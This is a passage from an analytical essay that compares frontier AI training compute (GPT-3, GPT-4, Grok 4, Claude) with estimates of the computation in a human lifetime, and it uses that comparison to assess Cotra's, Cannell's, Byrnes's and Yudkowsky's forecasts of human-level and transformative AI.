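|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Lowest synapse count and firing rate, 1 FLOP per spike | 2,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 10^14 | Moravec's scaling up of the retina | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's central figure | 20 | 100 | 500 |
| 10^16 | Cannell's conversion to dense operations | 2 | 10 | 50 |
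| 10^17 | Top of Carlsmith's main range | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| 10^18 | Emulation of a network of spiking neurons | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 10^21 | Roughly, a deep network for every neuron | 0.00002 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |

If the brain's work takes only 10^13 FLOP/s, training Grok 4 took 50,000 times as much computation as a person's brain does in 32 years. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the brain does as much computation in 32 years as it takes to train a 10^26 FLOP model. At 10^18 FLOP/s, it does 50 times as much in that period as training GPT-4 took.

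Some published estimates of the brain's compute rate fall outside the table. AI Impacts lists estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, which would put GPT-4's ratio between 20,000 and 2 × 10^-12. This range is a poor measure of today's uncertainty because AI Impacts has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015, and because the list mixes estimates of the compute needed to perform the brain's tasks with estimates of the compute needed to emulate its biology in detail.

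### Break-even brain rates

The *break-even brain rate* is the rate at which a model's training compute equals the human lifetime total. Setting R to 1 in the formula gives

break-even brain rate = C ÷ T

To match GPT-4's training compute over a learning span of 10^9 seconds (about 32 years), a brain would need to run at 2 × 10^25 ÷ 10^9 = 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The required speed is 10^17 FLOP/s for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s for Grok 4. Ending the learning span at 18 years instead of 32 would raise all three speeds by a factor of about 1.8.

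The compute ratio is a model's break-even rate divided by the estimated brain rate. If the brain needs 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, for example, the ratio is about 7 for GPT-4 and 170 for Grok 4.

Checking whether the brain exceeds a break-even rate requires an estimate from neuroscience. In Carlsmith's mechanistic method, between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes reach synapses each second. At the logarithmic midpoint of 10^14, the brain would match GPT-4's training compute only if each spike took 200 FLOP to model, and Grok 4's only if it took 5,000. Carlsmith's upper figure is 100, so at that spike rate both models used more computation than the person.

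At 10^15 spikes per second, the human total would match GPT-4's training compute if each spike took 20 FLOP. Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for the rise and decay of current at a synapse, which would make the human total twice GPT-4's. Matching Grok 4 would take 500 FLOP per spike.

The break-even rates can also be compared with the compute needed to model each neuron's decision to fire. Spread over 10^11 neurons, GPT-4's break-even rate is 200,000 FLOP/s per neuron and Grok 4's is 5 million. Izhikevich's model of a neuron takes 13,000 FLOP/s, far below both. The more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley model takes 1.2 million. If every neuron needed that much detail, the human lifetime total would be about six times GPT-4's training compute and a quarter of Grok 4's.

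Updating every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Grok 4's break-even rate falls in the middle of that range. So even for the largest known training run, which total is larger can depend on whether updates without a spike count as part of the brain's work.

### How likely it is that a model exceeded a lifetime

Carlsmith thinks it is over 50% likely that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and under 10% likely that the brain needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s. These figures express his personal confidence rather than measured frequencies. All three break-even rates are above 10^15 FLOP/s, so by his rough estimates each of the three models more likely than not exceeded the human lifetime total.

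A more exact answer requires interpolating between his figures. A simple way is to treat the chance that the brain needs more than 10^15 FLOP/s as exactly 50%, and the chance that it needs more than 10^21 as exactly 10%. If the chance falls in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, it drops by 40 percentage points over six orders of magnitude, or 6.7 points for each. GPT-4's break-even rate is 1.3 orders of magnitude above 10^15, so the probability that GPT-4 exceeded a human lifetime is

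50% + 1.3 × 6.7% ≈ 59%

This method probably puts too much weight on very high estimates of the brain's computing rate. It gives a 37% chance that the brain needs more than 10^17 FLOP/s, although Carlsmith writes that he sees little strong positive evidence that even models closely resembling the brain would need that much.

An alternative is to assume a bell curve for the logarithm of the brain rate, centred on 15, with 80% of the probability between 13 and 17. The 80% is an assumption, because Carlsmith calls that range plausible without giving it a probability. The curve's standard deviation is 1.56 orders of magnitude. GPT-4's break-even rate is 1.3 orders of magnitude above the centre, or 1.3 ÷ 1.56 = 0.83 standard deviations, so the probability that the brain rate is below break-even is about 80%.

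| Training compute | Break-even brain rate | Probability of exceeding a lifetime, straight line | Probability of exceeding a lifetime, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) | 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 59% | 80% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s | 63% | 90% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 68% | 96% |

The bell curve may err in the other direction, because it gives less than a one in 10,000 chance that the brain needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s. That seems overconfident when neuroscientists disagree about what a single neuron computes. Averaging the two estimates gives about 70% for GPT-4 and just over 80% for Grok 4.

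Errors in the training compute estimate matter less. If OpenAI trained GPT-4 with half as much computation as Epoch AI estimates, the probability for GPT-4 falls by two percentage points on the straight line and six on the bell curve.

### Which inputs matter most

| Input | Range | Width in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Brain rate | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s | 4 |
| Undisclosed training compute | 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 1 |
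| Sleep and childhood brain activity | 0.6 to 1.6 times the usual 30-year total | 0.4 |
| Learning span | 18 to 32 years | 0.25 |

Some developers keep their models' training compute secret. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a typical case, the ratio at the central brain rate could be anywhere from 11 to 100. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI considers 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP the probable range, which gives a ratio between 50 and 200. Ritchie warns that outside estimates can be off by a factor of 30. An error that large would widen the range, but it would still be much narrower than the range for the brain.

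According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate Claude's training compute. If he is right, the compute ratios calculated from published figures for Claude models are too high. Nesov's revised estimate for the Opus 4 series, in his comment on backslashN's post, lowers its ratio at the central brain rate from 300 to about 70.

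If the errors are independent and each range is equally likely to contain the true value, the widths combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(4² + 1² + 0.4² + 0.25²) ≈ 4.1 orders of magnitude

If every company published its exact training compute, the combined width of the uncertainty would shrink only to 4.0 orders of magnitude. Narrowing the range of estimates for the brain's rate from four orders of magnitude to two would shrink it to 2.3. Better information about AI models would therefore hardly improve the comparison with the brain.

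Measurement cannot remove all of the uncertainty about the brain, because some of it comes from how people define the brain rate. In an appendix to his report, Carlsmith asks how many operations a machine would need to play the video game *Donkey Kong* the way an old microprocessor, the MOS 6502, does. The answer depends on whether the machine must copy each transistor, each logic gate or only the chip's overall design. He thinks there is no single right answer, even though engineers understand the chip completely. Likewise, people who fully understood the brain would still have to choose how much of its detail a machine must copy.

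### Testing "only a few orders of magnitude"

Some people infer from the compute ratio that the brain learns only a few orders of magnitude more efficiently than deep learning. They assume that the brain runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s, that its training consists of a single lifetime, that the human and AI totals count operations in the same sense, and that the two learners acquired comparable abilities.

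To test the premise about the brain rate, suppose that "a few" means between one and three, so that the compute ratio must lie between 10 and 1,000. Dividing each break-even rate by 1,000 and by 10 gives the brain rates for which this is true:

- GPT-4: 2 × 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s
- a model trained with 10^26 FLOP: 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s
- Grok 4: 5 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s

The gap is a few orders of magnitude for all three models only if the brain rate is between 5 × 10^14 and 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The central estimate of 10^15 falls within that range, but a rate ten times lower or higher would not. Grok 4's ratio would be 5,000 at 10^14 FLOP/s, which is too large to fit the description, and GPT-4's would be only 2 at 10^16, which is hardly a gap.

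The bell curve gives a rough probability for each outcome:

| Compute ratio | GPT-4 | 10^26 FLOP | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | 14% | 26% | 42% |
| 10 to 1,000 | 44% | 48% | 44% |
| 1 to 10 | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| Less than 1 | 20% | 10% | 4% |

For each model, the chance of a ratio between 10 and 1,000 is slightly under one half. If Grok 4's ratio is outside that range, it is probably above 1,000. If GPT-4's is outside the range, it is more likely to be below 10, and may be below 1, which would mean that human lifetime learning takes more compute than training GPT-4 did. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower brain rates stronger, and giving them extra weight would make a very large ratio more likely.

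The word "only" suggests a weaker claim, that the gap is at most three orders of magnitude. On the same curve, the probability of this is 86% for GPT-4, 74% for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and 58% for Grok 4. But these percentages include cases in which the person used more operations than the model, so the brain had no advantage.

If every neuron did as much computation as the deep network that Beniaguev's team trained to imitate one, the brain would perform 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. GPT-4's training would then have taken one hundred-thousandth of the computation in a human lifetime. The comparison would give no evidence that brains learn with less computation than AI models, so people who stress the complexity of individual neurons cannot also cite the usual compute ratio as proof of the brain's efficiency.

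Counting a single lifetime is reasonable for a comparison with one training run. Counting evolution instead would make the human total far larger than any model's training compute, whatever the estimate of the brain's computing speed.

The assumption that both totals count operations in the same sense is weaker. Training compute is the number of operations the chips performed, including any that a better algorithm could have avoided, while the brain rate is an estimate of how many operations per second would be enough for a computer to do what the brain does.

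Carlsmith suggests testing any definition of the brain's computing rate on a machine whose rate is known. For an Nvidia V100 chip, a good definition should give the chip's actual rate, about 10^14 FLOP/s. A definition based on the least computation needed for the chip's task can fail this test. If the chip is running a wasteful program, a better program could do the same job with fewer operations, so the definition would give too low a number.

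The same problem affects the compute ratio. If neurons are so noisy and redundant that a clever program could do the brain's work at 10^13 FLOP/s, GPT-4's ratio would be 2,000, but part of that would reflect the program's efficiency rather than the brain's. A like-for-like comparison would also have to replace GPT-4's training compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP with the least compute that could produce the same abilities, which is unknown but presumably well below that figure. Very high ratios based on a low estimate of the brain's FLOP/s therefore need particular caution.

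GPT-4 and a 32-year-old did not acquire the same abilities, so even an exact compute ratio would not measure learning efficiency. Measuring efficiency requires comparing the computation used to reach the same level of performance.

### The direction since GPT-3

The change in the ratio from one model to another is much easier to establish than its size, because the brain rate and the learning span cancel out:

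R₂ ÷ R₁ = C₂ ÷ C₁

Grok 4's ratio is 25 times GPT-4's for any estimate of the brain's compute, as long as both ratios use the same brain rate and learning span. The accuracy of this comparison depends heavily on the training compute figures.

GPT-3 is a sensible starting point because Epoch AI found that the largest language models caught up with the most compute-intensive AI systems of any kind around mid-2020. At the central brain rate, GPT-3's training compute of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP gives a ratio of 0.3, compared with 20 for GPT-4 and 500 for Grok 4.

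From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the ratio grew by a factor of about 1,700 in five years, or 4.4 times a year. This is consistent with Epoch AI (2026), which estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, or grown by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. At that pace, an error of one order of magnitude in the brain rate shifts the date at which models matched a human lifetime's compute by about 17 months.

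If the brain rate is 10^13 FLOP/s, training GPT-3 took 30 times as much computation as a human lifetime. At 10^15, the trend implies that the largest language model matched a human lifetime's computation about nine months after GPT-3. At 10^17, parity came in February 2025 with Grok 3, the first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data.

At the central brain rate, a person at first used three times as much computation as the model, but later the model used 500 times as much as the person. The gap has widened since models overtook people, so the raw compute ratio does not support the idea that the brain's advantage is closing.

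The human lifetime total and the models' training compute have moved closer together only if the brain's rate is very high. At 10^21 FLOP/s, the human total is about 3 million times GPT-3's training compute but only 2,000 times Grok 4's. At that rate, the models used less computation than a person, and their apparent advantage has been shrinking.

The ratios for the largest known run and the typical frontier model have changed differently since 2025. At the central brain rate, the ratio is about 460 for Grok 3 and below 100 for most Claude models of 2026, and a reasonable guess for GPT-5 is about 50. A typical Claude model's ratio is thus less than a quarter of Grok 3's, but this compares one company's unusually large run with another company's ordinary ones. A Claude model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP would still have a ratio more than 300 times GPT-3's, and even one trained with a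 tenth of that would have a ratio about 30 times GPT-3's.

Anthropic's figures may also be unusually low. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that the company cannot see its rivals' training data but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. He also thought progress could speed up even if training runs did not grow much. The raw ratio could then level off while models kept improving.

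## The lifetime total as a forecast of what human-level AI would need

At the central brain rate, the human lifetime total is 10^24 FLOP, which AI training runs passed in 2022. Someone who believed that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a person uses while growing up should have expected it around then. In 2020, Cotra examined this idea as one of six hypotheses in her forecast. She called it the *lifetime anchor* and thought it unlikely.

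Her forecast is about transformative AI, which differs slightly from human-level AI. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she defined it as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. AI could match people at most intellectual work for some time before growth rose that much, because businesses are slow to change how they operate.

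### From 10^24 to 10^28 FLOP

Cotra multiplied her range of estimates for the brain rate by a learning span of 10^9 seconds, which gives a median of 10^24 FLOP. She then multiplied by a factor for how much less efficiently an AI system learns than a brain. The median of that factor is about 1,000:

10^24 FLOP × 1,000 = 10^27 FLOP

Her most direct evidence for a large factor was that AI systems that were not close to transformative had already learned from many human lifetimes' worth of data. GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, needed 200 lifetimes of play, and AlphaStar needed 10,000.

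Cotra also expected a transformative model to run on about ten times as many operations per second as the brain. A larger model needs more data and more computation for each piece of data, so training it would take roughly 100 times as much computation. Comparisons between technology and nature also suggested that training would need more computation. Christiano had found that human-made devices tend to be 10 to 1,000 times worse than their natural counterparts in energy use, and 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in the cost of making them. Cotra thought that training a model is more like making a device than running one. Researchers might also have to use computation to give a model the head start that babies inherit.

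She settled on 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily", with a spread of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail towards high values.

That spread put substantial probability on training runs that companies could already afford in 2020. Cotra reasoned that if AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP were enough, some company would have built transformative AI by then, or at least something with a massive effect on the economy. She therefore set the probability of anything below 10^23 to roughly zero. Above that, she applied a reduction that gets smaller as compute increases and reaches zero at 10^27. If the reduction falls in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, 10^24 keeps a quarter of its original probability, 10^25 keeps half and 10^26 keeps three quarters. The cut removed about 30% of the hypothesis's probability. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, the median after the cut was about 10^28 FLOP.

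Finally, she weighed the lifetime anchor against her other hypotheses. Three of them assume a neural network that does about ten times as much computation per second as the brain. They differ in their "horizon", the length of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network has helped. The medians in the table come from Epoch AI's summary.

| Hypothesis | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
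|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of up to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of up to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of up to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | Not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime anchor had a weight of 5% and half of its probability was below 10^28 FLOP, so it added only about 2.5 percentage points to the chance that 10^28 FLOP would be enough.

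### Why Cotra gave it so little weight

One reason was a clash with the way neural networks scale. Cotra expected a transformative model to have about 3 × 10^14 parameters and to perform 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience, meaning the amount of data a person takes in each second. A budget of 10^27 FLOP pays for

10^27 ÷ 10^16 = 10^11 seconds of experience

That is about 1/3,000 of a second per parameter. Her extrapolation from existing networks implied that training would take roughly one example per parameter, so even at one second per example, the available time would be thousands of times too short.

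She saw two ways around this. Researchers might find a way to train a brain-sized network on far less data than the trends implied, but she knew of no plausible route to that. Or a much smaller network might be enough, one that performs 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per second of experience, has a similar number of parameters and learns from examples one to ten seconds long. At the upper end of those figures, with one example per parameter, training would take

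10^12 FLOP/s × 10 s × 10^12 examples = 10^25 FLOP

Cotra thought such a small network was quite unlikely to be enough, because it would mean engineers had found designs much more efficient than the brain's. She also thought short examples were somewhat unlikely to be enough, since important work may depend on planning over months or years.

Her other reason was that the lifetime anchor made transformative AI look too cheap. It implied a large probability that a training run costing between $30 million and $1 billion would produce it, and many companies could have paid that in 2020. The value AI adds to the economy would have had to jump directly from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to hundreds of trillions.

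The argument from price holds only if companies knew what to spend money on. In 2020 few people were confident that simply training larger language models would pay off. Companies raised their spending very quickly once GPT-3 and its successors had shown that it did. The absence of a $1 billion training run by 2020 was therefore weak evidence about what such a run could achieve.

### Byrnes's reply

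In 2021 Byrnes answered both of Cotra's reasons, starting from four assumptions:

- Human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm.
- That algorithm is fundamentally different from a deep neural network.
- It is simple enough for people to understand, though nobody understands it yet.
- Researchers will eventually work it out and use it to build transformative AI.

Byrnes says that he does not exactly believe these assumptions and offers no evidence for them. He only wants to show what would follow from them. If they were true, the scaling trends of deep networks would be irrelevant, because they describe a different kind of algorithm. The low price of a training run would be no objection either, since no company can buy one for an algorithm that nobody has discovered.

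He also thinks that Cotra's factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is already a number of computer operations, so it includes whatever is lost in translating a brain's work into a computer's. Byrnes compares this to estimating electricity use. At 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s draws 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much as a brain. Multiplying that by another 1,000 because human technology is generally less efficient than nature would give 200 megawatts, which would clearly be a mistake because the 200 kilowatts already includes the computer's inefficiency.

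Byrnes guesses that the true factor is well below one, at least after engineers have had a few years to write efficient versions of the algorithm. He points out that simulating a circuit of about 30 neurons that sends a wave of activity round in a loop takes far more computation than calculating a sine wave with a single line of code. Chips are also about ten million times faster than neurons, so programmers can use methods that brains cannot. He concludes that training such a system could plausibly cost less than $10 million.

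The charge of double counting is fair against Cotra's comparison with manufactured devices, but it does not apply to her point about data, because GPT-3 was trained on 100 lifetimes of text however fast the brain computes. Byrnes answers that point by assuming an algorithm that learns from as little data as a person does. His reply depends most heavily here on the algorithm being unlike deep learning. Carlsmith also assumes the right software in his rate, and Cotra includes part of her factor to allow for researchers not having it.

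So the objection doesn't undermine a factor above one for deep learning. The factor could well be one or less for a brain-like algorithm, but the date of human-level AI would then depend on when somebody discovers that algorithm, which the lifetime total doesn't help predict. The training runs of the past six years cannot test Byrnes's guess, because they all used deep networks.

### Cannell's model of capability

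Cannell took almost the opposite view in 2022. He argued that the brain has no special algorithm, and that a person is more capable than a cat, or GPT-3 more capable than its predecessors, mainly because of more computation during learning. His formula is

performance ≈ operations per step × number of training steps

The right-hand side is the lifetime total for an animal and the training compute for a network. He calculated it for brains, parts of brains and artificial networks, and listed them in order.

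| System | Compute (FLOP) | Ability, in Cannell's account |
|---|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10^17 | Controls a body in varied surroundings |
| AlexNet (2012) | 5 × 10^17 | Classifies photographs |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10^20 | Plays Go at professional level |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 | Ambush, play, curiosity |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 | Uses tools, makes plans |
| VPT | 5 × 10^22 | Plays the video game Minecraft |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | Many language tasks |
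| Chinchilla | 6 × 10^23 | Many language tasks |
| Language areas of the human cortex | 10^24 | Human language |
| Human brain | 10^25 | General intelligence |

For the honey bee, he multiplied a billion synapses by 100 operations a second and by a million seconds, or about ten days, the time a bee takes to mature. For the human, he multiplied 10^16 FLOP/s, a rate he had converted from sparse to dense operations, by 10^9 seconds.

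Cannell then extended the trend in training compute. He expected AI about as capable as a raven between 2016 and 2024 and about as capable as a person between 2026 and 2032. He gave a 75% chance of human-level AI by 2032. He acknowledged that human-level AI might also require some new algorithms, but thought researchers would find them soon after they had enough computation to experiment with.

The orderly pattern in the table comes from examples that Cannell chose and ranked himself. He says he chose them semi-randomly, based on importance, before doing any calculations. That gives some protection against picking cases to fit, but he considered only successful systems, so the list leaves out networks that used a lot of compute but performed poorly. He does include one extreme case, the computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which performed 5 × 10^28 FLOP and learned nothing. Cannell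 accepts that computation limits ability but does not guarantee it.

Ranking the animals is uncontroversial, and so is ranking GPT-3 above earlier language models. Merging the two lists is difficult because animals and AI systems do such different things, like finding flowers and playing Go. Cannell asks readers to imagine a committee of experts ranking the systems, but no such committee met, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement. For example, Cannell first wrote that VPT played Minecraft as well as expert humans. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who helped to organize a Minecraft competition for AI, called that wildly false, and Cannell changed the claim to say that VPT could craft diamond tools. He still placed VPT somewhere between a cat and a raven, while Shah would have put it well below a cat.

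The conversion to dense operations matters even more. Without it, every animal's figure would be 100 times lower, while the networks' figures would not change. The animals would stay in the same order, but the human brain would drop to 10^23 FLOP, and Cannell's formula would rank GPT-3 above people, contrary to the general view in 2022. The apparent agreement between animals and networks therefore depends on a conversion factor that could easily be ten times too large or too small.

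The formula also doesn't account for improvements in methods. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown found that a 2019 network could classify photographs as well as AlexNet with 44 times less training compute. Cannell's scale places AlexNet slightly above a honey bee, but the 2019 network used only about 10^16 FLOP, a tenth of the bee's figure. A formula like his can describe the best systems of one period, but the compute needed for a given ability falls as methods improve.

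### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects the whole approach, mainly because better methods could reduce the computing power a mind requires. He argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the available computing power, but they have no good measure of the knowledge and know almost nothing about how it changes the computing power required. Biology supplies a single figure, the computing power that natural selection needed using methods very unlike an engineer's.

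Yudkowsky compares the lifetime total and similar estimates to the brain's 20 watts. Nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy very differently. He expects them to use computation just as differently. He thinks people find a comparison of operations more persuasive only because they don't know how a brain or a future AI would use those operations.

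He thinks such estimates will usually turn out too high if they assume today's best method, because knowledge accumulates. He is also confident that someone who knew how could build a mind as capable as a person's with fewer operations per second than the brain usefully performs. A brain has time for only about 100 steps in a row when it recognizes something, so it does a vast number of things at once, whereas a chip can do billions of steps in a row. A fast sequential machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse is often impossible.

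Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, the foundation for which Cotra wrote her report, replied that electrical power would be a reasonable guide if AI had improved steadily as its power use rose, and had shown insect-like abilities when it used about as much power as an insect. AI's abilities have followed that pattern with computation. He also read Cotra's forecast as a rough upper limit, as does Epoch AI in its summary. By the time someone can afford to build transformative AI by an expensive method, someone will probably have used that method or found a cheaper one.

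That is a good defence of the larger estimates in Cotra's table, but it gives little support to the lifetime total. A person's learning shows that 10^24 FLOP would probably be enough for someone who had the brain's learning algorithm and its inherited starting point. Deep learning researchers have neither. They might need much more compute, or they might find a method that needs less, so the lifetime total is neither an upper nor a lower limit for them.

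In the same essay, Yudkowsky suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with the methods of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Developers have since gone far beyond GPT-4 using reinforcement learning and sparse designs. This does not test exactly what he described, but he clearly expected less from this line of research than it has produced. He was right that new methods could change how AI uses computation, but wrong about sparse designs, which he gave as an example and did not expect to go anywhere.

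### What happened at 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

Training compute passed 10^24 FLOP in 2022 with Google's language model PaLM, which Epoch AI estimates used about 2.5 × 10^24. GPT-4 passed 10^25 in 2023, and Grok 3 passed 10^26 in 2025.

| Level passed | Model | Which estimate this matches | What leading models of the period could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | PaLM, 2022 | The uncorrected lifetime total; Cannell's figure for human language areas | Write fluently, but with weak memory and reasoning |
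| 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4, 2023 | Cannell's figure for the human brain | By mid-2024, tasks that take a person about 30 minutes |
| 10^26 FLOP | Grok 3, 2025 | A tenth of Cotra's lifetime median before she cut the low values | Tasks of about an hour in early 2025 and more than a day by late 2026 |

In 2022 Cannell judged that language models had mastered syntax and much of the meaning of language, but still lacked longer-term memory, coherence and general reasoning. This assessment fits his figure for the brain's language areas quite well. A forecast of 10^24 FLOP, without a correction for less efficient learning, would already have been wrong.

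The later entries come from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled human if the model is to complete it half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) puts the horizon on tasks with checkable answers at about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026. The horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months. It showed no unusual change when training compute passed 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, and most of its growth came later.

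Whether these models count as human-level depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) forecast that by the end of 2026 AI would complete half of all software tasks that would take a person years, if the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. For 90% reliability, it forecast task lengths closer to hours or days. Scott Alexander defines human-level AI as the ability to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he gave a 25% chance of reaching it by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. By Cotra's definition, these models are not human-level, because economic growth has not risen tenfold.

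Cannell's forecast has held up well so far. His window for human-level AI opened this year, and models are close enough to that level in many kinds of work that 2032 looks like a reasonable latest date. His formula has been less accurate. GPT-4 was trained with twice the compute he estimated for a human brain but was far from matching a person. Most Claude models of 2026 are much more capable than Grok 3, though they used less compute. Epoch AI (2026) credits reasoning models for the faster progress on leading benchmarks in 2025, and their gains came largely from a new way of using compute.

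Cotra's lifetime anchor is harder to score, because all her estimates assume the methods of 2020. To compare a later model with them, its training compute must be multiplied by the gain from better methods since then. For the lifetime anchor she assumed that the compute required would halve every 3.5 years. Over the five years to mid-2025, that makes Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP equivalent to about 1.3 × 10^27, well short of her median of 10^28. Later estimates put the improvement at about threefold a year:

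5 × 10^26 × 3^5 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

By that figure, Grok 4's training compute was 12 times the median, yet the model was not transformative. This counts against the lower half of her range, though half of the probability lay above 10^28, some of it far above.

Developers nevertheless built something close to what she considered the most plausible way for the lifetime anchor to be right. She had imagined a network much smaller than a brain, performing 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per second of experience and learning from short examples. At the reading speed she used, four words a second, and with two tokens per word, Trinity Large performs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per second. A model with 450 billion active parameters, Nesov's latest guess for the Opus 4 series, performs about 7 × 10^12. Both learned mainly by predicting the next token, a very short task, at least until reinforcement learning became a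 large part of training.

By 2022 Cotra had moved some way towards this view. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Among her reasons, she thought it more likely that training on short tasks would be enough, she had lowered the bar for calling AI transformative, and progress had been faster than she expected.

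One commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, to explain why a small network might be enough. Chinchilla's developers had shown that networks of the time were too large for the amount of data they learned from. An animal can get more data only by living longer or taking in more each second, both of which are very hard, so evolution may have made brains larger than they would need to be if data were easier to get. A smaller network with much more data could then do the same work. If that is right, the brain's rate of computation is a poor guide to the size of network that AI needs. Total training compute could still be close to a human lifetime's, because the smaller network would train on more data, but that would be a coincidence.

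### Why Cotra's dates were late

Cotra's full forecast combined all the hypotheses with projections of spending, hardware prices and algorithms. It gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. By early 2026, a median in the 2050s looked much too late to most people who follow the subject. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten that February, attributes most of the discrepancy to one input.

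The input was the speed of algorithmic progress. Alexander drew on a 2025 review by John Crox that compared the forecast with Epoch AI's data for the years since 2020. The comparison uses effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

| Growth per year | Cotra's forecast | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

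Over five years, growth of 3.6 times a year comes to a factor of about 600, and growth of 10.7 times a year to about 140,000. The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of more than 200. Algorithms account for a factor of 65, and faster growth in training compute accounts for a further factor of 3.5.

Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her forecast. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown, whose results imply that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on something as broad as transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten explains that this adjustment was in the wrong direction and that even 1.7 times a year would have been far too slow. Later research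 found that the measured speed of progress varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task with few improvements left to find, whereas the hardest tasks still had many.

A commenter on the Astral Codex Ten review suggested another explanation, that social pressure may have favoured a respectable-sounding date. If the figure for algorithmic progress had been higher, some other input might have been adjusted to compensate. Alexander answered that Cotra had little freedom, because only one usable study of algorithmic progress existed when she wrote. The commenter replied that her 2022 update brought the dates forward by changing about five other things, so a reasonable version of the same model could have given earlier dates from the start. This shows that Cotra had more freedom than Alexander allowed, but not that social pressure influenced her choices.

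Cotra's low weight on the lifetime anchor did not make the forecast late. Alexander finds that the highest and lowest hypotheses roughly cancel out, so keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would hardly have changed the dates. He also thinks events have ruled out the shortest horizons, because models can already do tasks that take people seconds and are not yet transformative. But the horizon in Cotra's model describes the examples a network learns from, not the length of the tasks it can do. Models that learned largely by predicting one token at a time now complete tasks lasting hours, which makes short horizons look more plausible than they did in 2020.

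Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was partly right. The new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected has not appeared, and progress has been smooth enough to measure in effective compute. But Yudkowsky also argued that human-level AI would come well before the 2050s, either because deep learning would succeed early, as it has, or because researchers would find something better while they waited.

The researcher Tom Davidson published a later version of the model in 2023, with a median of 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into it, that date moved to 2030. The same correction would have made the lifetime anchor's forecast too early. GPT-3 used 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and growing 10.7 times a year from there, effective compute would have reached the anchor's median of 10^28 FLOP in late 2024. If transformative AI arrives in 2030 and effective compute keeps growing at that rate, the anchor's median will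 have been about five years early and more than five orders of magnitude too low.

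## What the ratio says about learning efficiency

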